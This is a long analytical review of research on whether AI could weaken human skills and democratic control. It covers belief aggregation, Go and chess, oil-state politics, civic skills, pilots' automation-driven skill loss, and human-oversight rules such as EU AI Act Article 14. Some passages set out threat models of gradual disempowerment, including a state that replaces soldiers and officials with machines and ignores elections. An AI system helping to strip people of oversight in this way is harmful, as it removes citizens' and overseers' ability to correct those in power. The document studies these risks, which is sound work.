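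An AI system trained almost entirely on posts from the large town would pull everyone closer to 10 and widen the gap, while one that gave the small town more weight could narrow it. But developers don't know exactly who listens to whom or who relies on AI, so Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues look for training weights that would help in a range of plausible societies. Such weights exist if the system updates slowly enough, but there are practically none if it updates too fast, because it then keeps training on beliefs it has just shaped. Giving a minority extra weight can help in a moderately segregated society but backfire in a highly segregated one.

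Local sources of advice, such as a town newspaper or a website about one subject, improve learning in every society the model covers. Each draws on people who know about its topic and mainly influences its own community, so a mistake about fishing doesn't spread to what people believe about farming. Replacing these sources with a single global AI system makes learning worse on at least one topic. It may improve learning on others, so people wouldn't necessarily know less overall.

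The model leaves out an important way of correcting mistakes, because nobody receives new evidence after the start. A real farmer whose crop failed would have reason to doubt the shared belief. The good results for local sources also depend on those sources drawing on well-informed people, which some local newspapers and online groups don't do.

*Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports similar evidence from a simulation without AI. Mixing solvers with different abilities always helped. But in the long run, groups did best when neighbours in the network knew similar things, because different neighbourhoods then preserved different knowledge. This suggests that it could be enough for communities to differ from one another and keep some independence from any shared source of advice, even if not every person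 has wide interests.

None of this research tests whether narrower output weakens a society's control. The aggregation model measures how accurate a shared belief is, and the studies of stories, scientific papers and forum questions measure what people produced. A direct test might compare public consultations before and after residents began using chatbots to write to officials, then check whether officials overlooked problems that residents used to raise.

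### What Go and chess show

AI doesn't always make people less original. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals made better decisions and more often played moves not seen in earlier games.

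Professional Go players study with AI but have to play without it, which may help explain why they improved. However, if they all learn from the same programs, they may adopt the same new moves, and so play in new ways without playing differently from one another.

Chess is better evidence that people will keep practising a skill when machines far surpass them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's engines are much stronger than any human. People still learn chess, study it for years and watch others play, because they enjoy the game and admire those who are good at it. This supports the first step of the argument when people value an activity in itself, but it gives much less reason to expect them to keep practising skills they value mainly for the results, such as tax accounting.

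But human skill at chess gives people no say over how the best chess is played. Engines play it, and professionals use them to find out which openings are sound. A grandmaster who disagrees with a strong engine about a move is usually wrong, so even experts can do little to catch its mistakes.

People control human chess. Federations forbid players to consult engines during games, set time limits and decide who may compete. Their control depends on players accepting the rules, and officials don't have to be strong players to enforce them. Banning engines also does little harm, because nobody's health or safety depends on the quality of the moves.

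## Whether being needed, or being educated, gives people political power

Some governments live on oil revenue and need little of their citizens' money or work. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether people in these countries have less power as a result. Others have studied whether education makes people more active in politics. Most of this research isn't about AI, but it comes closest to testing the third step of the argument, that individual ability adds up to societal control.

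### How oil revenue could weaken the public

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits Hussein Mahdavy's 1970 work on Iran with the modern meaning of "rentier state", a state that receives large rents from abroad. A rent is income far above the cost of producing something. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money must go directly to the state, and that only a few people produce it while the rest distribute or spend it.

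The usual explanation of why such states are undemocratic starts with taxes. Monarchs in early modern England and France needed money, and the people who paid it demanded a say in government. A ruler with enough oil can tax people lightly or not at all, so they have less reason to demand a say and little or no tax to withhold if the ruler ignores them. The ruler can also spend the oil money on patronage, police and soldiers, or on keeping businesses and associations dependent on the state.

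Another explanation is more about skill. According to the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom Ross cites, economic growth usually moves people into jobs where they get used to thinking for themselves and gain specialised skills that give them bargaining power against elites. Oil can make a country rich without creating many such jobs.

The histories of individual countries give mixed support to the tax explanation. After the discovery of oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchants they had relied on. In Jordan, pressure for representation grew in the 1980s after foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell. But John Waterbury, a specialist on the region, found little evidence that taxation had ever led people in the Middle East to demand democracy. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but the rebels did not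 ask for a parliament.

### What Ross found in 113 countries

Ross tested the idea with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country from 0 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic), and predicted its score from conditions five years earlier. These included the country's previous score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, and its exports of oil and other fuels as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). He also allowed for differences between years and for membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

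Each additional percentage point of GDP from fuel exports went with a score 0.0346 lower. A country that depended on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in the mid-1990s, with exports worth about 45% of GDP, would therefore score about 1.5 points lower. But oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tended to be more democratic. The model's net effect for a country that had no oil before is:

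change in score = −0.0346 × S + 0.922 × ln(Y₁/Y₀)

S is fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and Y₀ and Y₁ are income per person before and after the discovery. Suppose a country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 each finds oil that earns it $10 billion a year. Its GDP rises from $34.4 billion to $44.4 billion, and oil makes up 22.5% of the new total. After five years, the oil has lowered the score by 0.78 points and the extra income has raised it by 0.24, for a net loss of 0.54.

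In a country that starts with $8,000 per person, the same oil field lowers the score by only 0.16. Ross concludes that oil does more harm in poor countries. But the formula guarantees a smaller drop in the richer country, because the same field makes up a smaller share of a larger economy. He didn't test whether oil worth, say, 20% of GDP does less harm in a rich country than in a poor one.

Part of the association comes from the Middle East, where many oil states are. When Ross controlled for whether a country was in the Middle East or sub-Saharan Africa, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 40% but remained statistically significant. Exports of food and other farm products did no apparent harm to democracy. This fits the idea that people have influence when others need them, since farming employs many people and the money from its exports mostly goes to private sellers.

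Other minerals are harder to explain. Mining also produces large rents with few workers, and in this study other minerals seemed to do at least as much harm as oil. But *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) says that more recent studies have linked only oil to fewer transitions to democracy. If being needed were all that mattered, copper should have about the same effect as oil when it brings a government as much money.

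To find out why oil matters, Ross added possible explanations to the model one at a time. If oil weakens democracy by making taxes unnecessary, for example, oil's estimated effect should shrink once the model includes taxes.

| Added to the model | Countries with more of it were | Estimated effect of oil |
|---|---|---|
| Share of government revenue from taxes | More democratic | 17% smaller |
| Government consumption | Less democratic | 7% smaller |
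| Government's share of the economy | Less democratic | Unchanged |
| Military spending | Less democratic (weak evidence) | 6% smaller |
| Soldiers as a share of the workforce | Less democratic | 7% larger |

Taxes, the explanation closest to leverage, account for only about a sixth of the effect. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier, so people either respond to taxes quickly or not at all. His measure also includes taxes on company profits, so a state funded by taxes on a few AI companies would count as tax-funded even if ordinary people paid no tax. The result therefore can't show whether citizens gain influence when they pay the taxes themselves.

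Ross also looked at jobs and education. Countries where more men worked in industry or services were more democratic, as were those where more women worked in industry. Ross describes all four of his job measures as positively linked with democracy, but his results show the opposite for women in services. Enrolment in secondary school and college had no clear link with democracy. This hints that work gives people more power than schooling does, but the evidence is weak because the figures for secondary school covered only 48 countries. Ross also could not show that a shortage of such jobs explains the effect of oil, because that effect was not statistically significant in the smaller group of countries with data on jobs.

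### Do countries change when their oil income changes?

Kuwait and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and comparing countries can make the effects of those differences look like effects of oil. Researchers can reduce this problem with country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time and so remove the influence of anything about it that never changes. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, neither oil nor minerals had a significant effect. That is a serious weakness, although an effect is hard to detect this way when a country's reliance on oil changes little over 27 years.

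In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo argued that fixed differences between countries had misled earlier researchers. They collected data going back to 1800 and followed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy tended to decline as resource wealth grew in only eight of these countries. The two rose together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26.

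To test whether a country drifts towards a lower level of democracy when it earns more from oil, they also estimated a model for 163 countries that relates each year's change in democracy to the previous year's oil income and level of democracy. The estimated effect of oil on democracy was slightly positive. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse, the harm that natural wealth is supposed to do to a country.

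Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. The first was that researchers can't judge the effect of oil by looking only at countries that have it. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil became far more so. Similarly, if patients who took a drug recovered slowly and untreated patients recovered fast, doctors who saw only the first group might think the drug had worked.

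Their other objection was that oil had not always enriched governments. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Data from before this change are weak evidence of what happens when a state has the money. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949.

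The table shows the chance that a country would become democratic in a given year, for countries above and below $100 of oil per person.

| Period | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

If the chance stayed the same every year, a dictatorship without oil had a 56% chance of becoming democratic in the 22 years after 1980, compared with 29% for one with oil. For dictatorships that produced more than $500 of oil per person, the chance was 0.74% a year, or about 15% over the whole period.

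Andersen and Ross then allowed the effect of oil in their critics' model to change around 1980, and kept the country fixed effects. Oil now had a negative effect in the later period, and this effect was statistically significant when they placed the change in 1982 or any later year they tried up to 1990. The size of the effect depends heavily on the year chosen. In a related model, an increase of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowered a country's score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change was placed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it was placed in 1984.

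Even at its strongest, oil explained only 0.34% of the variation in democracy within countries since 1945. Andersen and Ross point out that most countries have little oil, and estimate that it explains 3% to 4.5% of the variation in the countries it could affect. They also admit that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change. In the same years, for instance, the end of the Cold War brought down governments across Eastern Europe, where few countries had much oil. The model controls for how democratic each country's region had become, but this may not remove the whole effect of such events.

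The gap that opened after 1980 is hard to dismiss and appears in the critics' own data, though they were right that comparisons between countries had overstated the case against oil. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is a narrower claim than that oil makes countries undemocratic.

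Even the narrower claim doesn't hold everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports research by Thad Dunning, who found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. He thinks rich people in very unequal countries fear democracy because poor voters may tax them, and fear it less when the state can fund itself from oil. This would offer little reassurance in a country that relied on AI for its income, because the profits would belong to rich people, and voters could share them only by taxing the owners.

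### What Norway had before the oil

In Ross's figures, Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13% of GDP in 1995, a higher share than Iran's in 1983, yet Norway is one of the most democratic countries. When Phillips Petroleum found the Ekofisk field in the North Sea in 1969, Norway's constitution was 155 years old, and both men and women had been able to vote since 1913. The country also had strong trade unions, competing parties and a civil service used to collecting taxes. These institutions decided how the oil money was used. In 1990 parliament created a fund to save oil revenue for later generations, and governments continued to tax both wages and consumer spending.

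Norway shows that a windfall need not destroy a democracy that already works. But it is only one country, and people cite it because things went well there. Venezuela, which has long depended on oil, held competitive elections for decades after 1958 but has since become authoritarian. However, Andersen and Ross mention other studies that found oil helped dictatorships survive but had no average effect on democracies, so Norway may be less of an exception than it seems.

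Norway's state still needs its people despite its oil wealth, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing them. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, the state taxes their work, and nurses, teachers and builders can still strike. The institutions that protected Norway from the harmful effects of oil wealth may have survived partly because Norwegians were still needed. In that case, other democracies couldn't count on similar institutions to protect them if AI took over most work.

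### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* for taxing the use of AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they compare states that would live on AI revenue with oil states. They say that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have used oil revenue to give their citizens jobs and public services. The mistake matters because the theory of the rentier state predicts that rulers will spend money to keep people content, so citizens may live well and still have no say.

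| | Oil state | State that lives on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work that brings in the revenue | Done by few people | Done by few people |
| Other work | Mostly done by people | Increasingly automated |
| Soldiers, police and officials | People, who can refuse orders | Could be mostly machines |
| First owner of the profits | Usually the state, since the 1970s | Private companies, perhaps abroad |

The two cases are most alike in their revenue. A few people bring in most of the money, and the government loses little if everyone else stops cooperating.

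But an oil state still needs many people for other things. The shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military, yet strikes by oil workers in 1978 cut off oil exports and helped to overthrow him. Oil states also need soldiers who will obey, and officials, doctors and teachers. If AI replaced most of these people, citizens would have less leverage than they do in today's oil states. Today's oil states are therefore a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

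Who owns the profits matters just as much. An oil field can't move, but Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology companies can shift their profits to low-tax countries. A government could then lose the taxes on wages without gaining much from AI, which would leave it poor. In the European history behind the theory, rulers who were short of money had to bargain with the people who had it. A government in this position would have to make concessions to AI companies, and workers who had lost their jobs would have little to offer. The evidence on oil doesn't cover this situation, because the effect on democracy appeared only once states were collecting the profits.

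On the most hopeful reading of the evidence, oil revenue mainly helps existing dictatorships survive. If AI revenue worked the same way, established democracies would have more time to protect themselves.

### Skills that people use in politics

The evidence on oil is almost no help in judging whether able citizens have more influence than less able ones. The best-known theory of how they might comes from the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady, who surveyed Americans about their political activity for *Voice and Equality* (1995). They argued that people stay out of politics because they can't take part, they don't want to, or nobody asked them. To take part, people need time, money and what the three call civic skills.

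Civic skills are the abilities to communicate and organise. The survey measured them by asking whether people had written letters, taken part in decisions at meetings, planned or chaired meetings, or given speeches, whether at work, in church or in a voluntary association. These activities need not be political, but someone who has run a church fundraiser has already learned much of what it takes to run a campaign against a new road. People who practised these skills more were also more active in politics than others with similar education and income.

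Some jobs give people more of this practice than others. A manager or a teacher often speaks at meetings, whereas a cleaner may never be asked to. Churches spread the practice more evenly. In other countries trade unions draw working people into politics, but American unions are weak, and Verba, Schlozman and Brady thought churches partly made up for this.

This theory is the closest to the idea that practice at ordinary tasks keeps a society in control of itself. It also suggests that if AI writes the letters, prepares the speeches and summarises the meetings, people may lose their practice at persuading and organising one another, even if they keep their professional skills. Tests of coding or radiology would not detect that loss. The survey can't establish that this would happen, though, because it measured people at only one time. People who enjoy public speaking may choose jobs that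 require it and also go into politics, in which case the practice might make little difference.

### Does more schooling make people take part?

Educated people vote more than others in many countries, including the United States. They may do so because of what they learned, but people who stay in school may also have been more likely to vote anyway. Researchers can't randomly assign children to more or less schooling, so they look for events that changed how long people studied for reasons unrelated to their interest in politics.

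Laws on schooling and child labour are one such source. Suppose a state makes children stay in school longer, and the average person affected gets an extra 0.2 years of schooling. If turnout among those people is later one percentage point higher than it would otherwise have been, the estimated effect is 1/0.2, or five points per year of schooling. The method depends on the law affecting turnout only through schooling. If the state also made voting easier, raising turnout by half a point, the estimate would be 2.5 points too high, because dividing by 0.2 multiplies the error by five.

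Thomas Dee used American child labour laws in this way in *Are There Civic Returns to Education?* (2004), and also compared people who had grown up with more or fewer two-year colleges nearby. With both methods, he found that education made people considerably more likely to vote and more supportive of free speech. It also seemed to make them read newspapers more often.

In *Does Education Improve Citizenship?* (2004), Kevin Milligan, Enrico Moretti and Philip Oreopoulos studied school-leaving laws in the United States and the United Kingdom. More schooling raised turnout only in the United States, although it was associated with greater interest in politics in both countries. The economists suspected that voter registration explained the difference, because Americans usually had to register themselves, while British officials actively registered people. When they looked only at registered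 Americans, the effect of schooling on voting was much smaller and closer to the British result.

If this is right, much of schooling's effect on American turnout came from helping people get past registration, an obstacle the government could have removed. Registering everyone automatically may raise turnout as much as years of additional education would, and much faster.

In *Education and Political Participation* (2011), Adam Berinsky and Gabriel Lenz were more sceptical that education makes people politically active. During the Vietnam War, American men could postpone military service by going to college, so men in the age groups most at risk of being drafted stayed in education longer than they otherwise would have. If college had this effect, these men should have taken part more in politics later in life, but Berinsky and Lenz found little reliable evidence that they did.

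The studies may disagree because they concern different people. School-leaving laws affect teenagers who would have left early, while the draft mostly affected young men who were already close to going to college. An extra year of education may have a larger effect on the first group. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because Dee also found a large effect of college. The threat of the draft may also have changed men's politics directly, making some more active and others more cynical, which could have hidden any effect of college. Finding "little reliable evidence" of an effect also doesn't rule out a modest one.

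These studies mainly measured whether people took part. None measured whether governments did what those people wanted, so even the largest estimate doesn't directly measure control.

### When education only buys a better place in the queue

Schooling became much more common in the United States in the second half of the 20th century, but voter turnout did not rise with it. To explain this, Norman Nie, Jane Junn and Kenneth Stehlik-Barry argued in *Education and Democratic Citizenship in America* (1996) that education affects citizens in two ways. It improves their thinking, which helps them understand politics and tolerate people they disagree with. It also sorts them into better jobs and better-connected social circles, where they are closer to the people who make decisions.

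The first effect depends on how much people learn, so everyone can gain from it. The second depends on how much they learn compared with others. Suppose 100 residents of a town want to see the mayor, who has time for ten and chooses those who make the best case. If a course makes all 100 equally better at this, the same ten get in. If it helps only the weakest half, some of them may displace others, but the mayor still sees ten people.

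If political influence works like this, making everyone more skilled may not give the public more influence. This is probably the strongest objection to the third step, because it applies even if practice keeps people skilled and skilled people take part more.

The studies of school-leaving laws can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of rank, because they compare people who got more schooling with people who got less, and the first group gained both. Milligan, Moretti and Oreopoulos calculated that American turnout would have fallen considerably further after 1964 if people had not become better educated. But that calculation assumes that the effects on individuals add up across the country, which Nie, Junn and Stehlik-Barry deny. A better test would compare whole states or countries where the overall level of schooling rose by different amounts, although these would differ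 in other ways too.

The queue also leaves out parts of politics. An election has no limit on the number of voters, and each vote counts the same however well the voter argues. In the example, the ten people who see the mayor may bring better evidence after the course, and the town may be better run as a result. A public that knows more can also notice when the mayor is lying, which would increase its influence over the mayor without changing any resident's rank.

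Rank also matters when some people have better AI than others. A resident could lose influence if property developers began sending the mayor hundreds of well-argued submissions written by AI, and keeping residents as skilled as they are now would not prevent this. If AI instead made all citizens equally worse at arguing their case, their influence relative to one another would stay the same, and the companies and officials who kept their own abilities or had the best AI would benefit.

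### Needed without power, and powerful without being needed

Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and both economies would stop without them, yet they can't vote and have little say in government. The cotton economy of the American South likewise depended on enslaved people, who had no political rights. Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what others need, and one worker who walks out is easy to replace or deport. The Iranian oil workers succeeded because they stopped work together.

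Pensioners in rich democracies are in the opposite position. Few employers need them, and many pay less tax than they receive in benefits, but politicians are careful not to offend them because they vote in large numbers and have organisations that speak for them. Their influence owes little to job skills, which many have not used for years.

These examples suggest that much of the political power that writers on AI attribute to skill or leverage comes from organisation. Organising can turn people's usefulness into bargaining power, and can give them influence even when they have little economic use. Rentier state theory allows for this, since it holds that oil governments keep independent groups from forming. Researchers disagree about whether governments do so deliberately. Kiren Chaudhry argues that Middle Eastern governments destroyed independent civic institutions on purpose in the 1970s,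 while Ruth First saw no consistent policy of this kind towards business owners in Libya. Ross had no good data on civic groups and could test the theory's claim about them only indirectly, through the size of government. That measure did not help explain the effect of oil.

If organisation matters most, the abilities most worth practising may be the civic skills that Verba, Schlozman and Brady described. People learn many of these skills at work, where somebody is also likely to ask them to join a union or sign a petition. Mass unemployment would therefore deprive people of a place to organise as well as a wage. Churches, clubs and neighbourhood groups could partly replace the workplace in this role, but only if people joined them without needing to.

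Even well-organised pensioners depend on people whose work the government needs. Their votes count because officials tally them honestly, judges uphold the result, and soldiers and police obey the winner. A government that could replace all these people with machines under its own control could ignore an election result.

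## Whether rules and institutions can keep people practised and in charge

Skilled workers depend on institutions, because employers decide whether they get to practise and laws determine whether anyone has to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will keep people involved once AI can do the work.

### How one institution can weaken another

People usually expect institutions to keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies and voters replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence laws and public attitudes to smoking. A company that grew rich by replacing workers could likewise spend its profits lobbying against the rules that protect them, and weaker rules would let it replace more workers.

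Attempts to repair one institution can make another more dangerous. If a state protects people from manipulative AI-made media, it gains power over what they read and watch. Giving citizens more direct power over the state also carries a risk, because the state will then follow voters' wishes even if such media have already changed them.

Competition also makes it harder to keep people involved. Rules that require their involvement usually cost money, and the more they cost, the more a company gains by getting round them. It might meet a requirement for human approval by paying somebody to click "approve" without checking the decisions. A country that gives up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, though they think these could give people time to find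 better solutions.

The tobacco example also shows that institutions can recover. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022, after doctors, courts and legislators turned against the industry. But this took more than half a century, and a country that restricts AI might lose business to its rivals, a risk it doesn't face when it discourages smoking.

### Institutions that were already weak

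Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that today's economies and states broadly give people what they want. Other writers think this is too generous. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human arguing that AI should remain a tool under human control, describes present governments as slow, distrusted and often captured by special interests.

Some abilities were also declining before chatbots could have had much effect. According to the US National Center for Education Statistics, 28% of American adults scored at literacy level 1 or below in 2023, up from 19% in 2017, and ChatGPT was released only in late 2022.

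The best-known evidence that the American public already lacks influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion on 1,779 policy questions with what the government later did. Once they allowed for the views of rich people and organised interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy.

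This result is weaker than it sounds, because rich and middle-income Americans usually agree. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle class on 47%. So ordinary Americans often get what they want, but perhaps partly because richer people want it too. If AI made the two groups' interests more opposed, ordinary Americans would lose that protection.

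### What pilots kept and what they lost

Aviation is probably the best evidence that institutions can keep people practised. Automated systems have flown airliners for decades, and for much of that time regulators have worried about what happens when a pilot has to take over.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew set routes with different amounts of automation and stayed on course almost every time. While descending towards the airport, they strayed from their assigned speed or altitude somewhat more often when flying by hand than on autopilot, but the differences could have been due to chance. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the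 pilot how to steer) turned off.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that flying by hand requires. The researchers took away the flight computer and asked them to navigate with radio beacons, an older method that none of them still practised. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but their main difficulty was keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

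In another test, the researchers secretly turned off the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills by staying engaged and closely following what the automation does. But the pilots who made more errors may simply have been less attentive in general. The study also has no record of how well these pilots navigated earlier in their careers, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

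A 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues gives firmer evidence of forgetting. Pilots trained until they were proficient, then stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their physical skill but got significantly worse at remembering procedures and working out their position.

Other studies found a greater decline in hand-flying skill. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did. These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only fairly large errors, such as being more than 10 knots off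 the assigned speed. A pilot can be noticeably rusty without making an error that large.

Chatbots take over planning, calculation and diagnosis, which are closer to the skills pilots lost than to the ones they kept. Pilots' retained ability to fly by hand is therefore little reassurance that analysts or doctors will keep their skills.

### What regulators asked of airlines

Some flying rules already require practice. Casner and colleagues note that American pilots lose the right to fly on instruments if they haven't done so for six months, but can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good weather. The difference reflects research showing that mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

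For airline pilots, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied heavily on advice. Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…* recounts that the FAA issued safety alerts about manual flying in 2013 and 2017. In 2016, the transport department's watchdog, the DOT Office of Inspector General, published an audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, after several accidents, including the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013.

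The audit cited an FAA estimate that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time. But AINonline's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016) reports that the FAA had no adequate way to assess whether pilots could still fly by hand or properly monitor the automation. AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills* reports that the FAA also hadn't checked whether its new requirements had led pilots to fly manually more often.

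The FAA's fullest guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), says every pilot should be fully able to fly the aircraft by hand. It encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals manually, when weather, traffic and fatigue allow. It also warns that many standard test exercises are too familiar to pilots to reveal true skill, and recommends unexpected ones. For instance, an examiner might ask for a hand-flown visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

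This guidance isn't binding, though it lists manoeuvres that airlines must already include in training, such as recovering from a stall. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

Extra training may not be enough. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the simulated failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that this training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for new ones.

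The rules can also work against each other. Airlines monitor flight data to catch unsafe flying, and a survey in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) found that pilots avoid practising manual flying because they fear triggering an alert. The report also describes an analysis at one large airline, where 30% of pilots used the rudder excessively after switching off the autopilot during an approach. Nobody seems to have shown that the FAA's guidance restored the skills it was meant to protect.

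### Why aviation had a better chance than most industries

Even this mixed record depends on conditions that few other industries share. The FAA can ground an airline or take away a pilot's licence. International standards also set minimum requirements for pilots in almost every country, so an airline can't easily undercut its rivals by hiring people who have hardly trained. This answers part of the competition objection, because a cost every company bears gives none an advantage.

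Pilots can practise handling an engine failure in a simulator as often as they like without endangering anyone. Software companies could similarly plant errors for their reviewers to find, but simulating ten years of running a pension fund is much harder.

People in aviation also learn from failures unusually well. A crash is obvious, flight recorders preserve evidence, and independent investigators publish their findings. Passengers avoid airlines they believe are dangerous, so airlines have a commercial reason to improve safety. When an AI system wrongly refuses somebody a loan, the applicant may never learn of the mistake, and other customers have no reason to leave the bank.

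Most importantly, airlines train pilots because airliners still can't fly without them, and pilots' unions can push for better training. If an aircraft could fly more safely with nobody on board, an airline would have little reason to keep paying for practice. Aviation therefore shows that institutions can partly maintain the skills of people they need, but not that they would do so for people they no longer need.

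### Laws that put a person in charge

Lawmakers have mostly tried to keep people in charge of AI by requiring human oversight. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess people for credit, or control safety features in machinery. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them.

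Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

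The requirement for authority is valuable, but awareness of automation bias is probably less useful. In the trial described earlier, wrong suggestions misled even doctors trained to use AI. Article 14 also does not require anyone to keep practising the work without AI. A recruiter could meet its requirements on paper after years of reading only the applications that a system had ranked highly.

Nobody yet knows how well Article 14 works, because it has hardly begun to apply. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission had argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to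 comply, and it presented the changes as part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive. This is the kind of pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though the delay doesn't prove that competition will defeat the law.

The Omnibus also reopened Article 4, which since February 2025 had required companies that develop or use AI to do their best to ensure their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", the knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have removed this duty and told the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy instead. Even the duty on companies wouldn't have kept people practised. A course on how language models work may teach a translator to distrust them, but she still needs to translate regularly to stay good at it.

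### When human oversight becomes a formality

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies relied on people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that such policies can do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use and by letting officials blame the person overseeing it when it fails.

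Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it, and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could review and reject the proposal. This would require less skill from each caseworker and more from the people who test and approve systems.

Weak institutions could still undermine his proposal, because an agency that wants to save money might commission a flattering study. But the agency would at least have to publish evidence that outsiders could criticise. The research he relied on mostly concerned older algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Newer experiments suggest that the problem it found also occurs with chatbots.

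European data protection law gives people some protection from important decisions made solely by a machine. When several drivers challenged their dismissal by Uber over alleged fraud, the company said its staff had been involved in the decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers had help from a union and a group that specialised in workers' data rights, and without that help they might never have learned how Uber reached its decisions.

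California's September 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone raises a similar question about how much a person has to do. A manager who investigates a complaint and talks to the employee has clearly made a decision, while one who approves 50 dismissals in an hour has only confirmed the system's choices. If courts treat both as human decisions, employers will have little reason to pay managers to investigate. The ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects.

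A strictly enforced ban could keep managers engaged in deciding whom to dismiss and give workers someone to argue with. But it would not preserve workers' leverage if an employer could still decide, after careful thought, to replace them all with AI.

### What the main proposals would preserve

The proposals below would preserve different things, and some would survive competition better than others.

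| Proposal | What it could preserve | Who would pay | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required practice without AI | Skill | Employers and their customers | Manageable if rivals face the same rule |
| AI that complements workers | Skill and leverage | Firms that give up cheaper automation, or taxpayers | Severe if full automation costs less |
| Taxes on AI use | Public revenue, but little leverage | Probably consumers | Companies may move or hide their use |
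| Stronger democratic participation | Engagement and political influence | Taxpayers and participants | Rival states may act faster |

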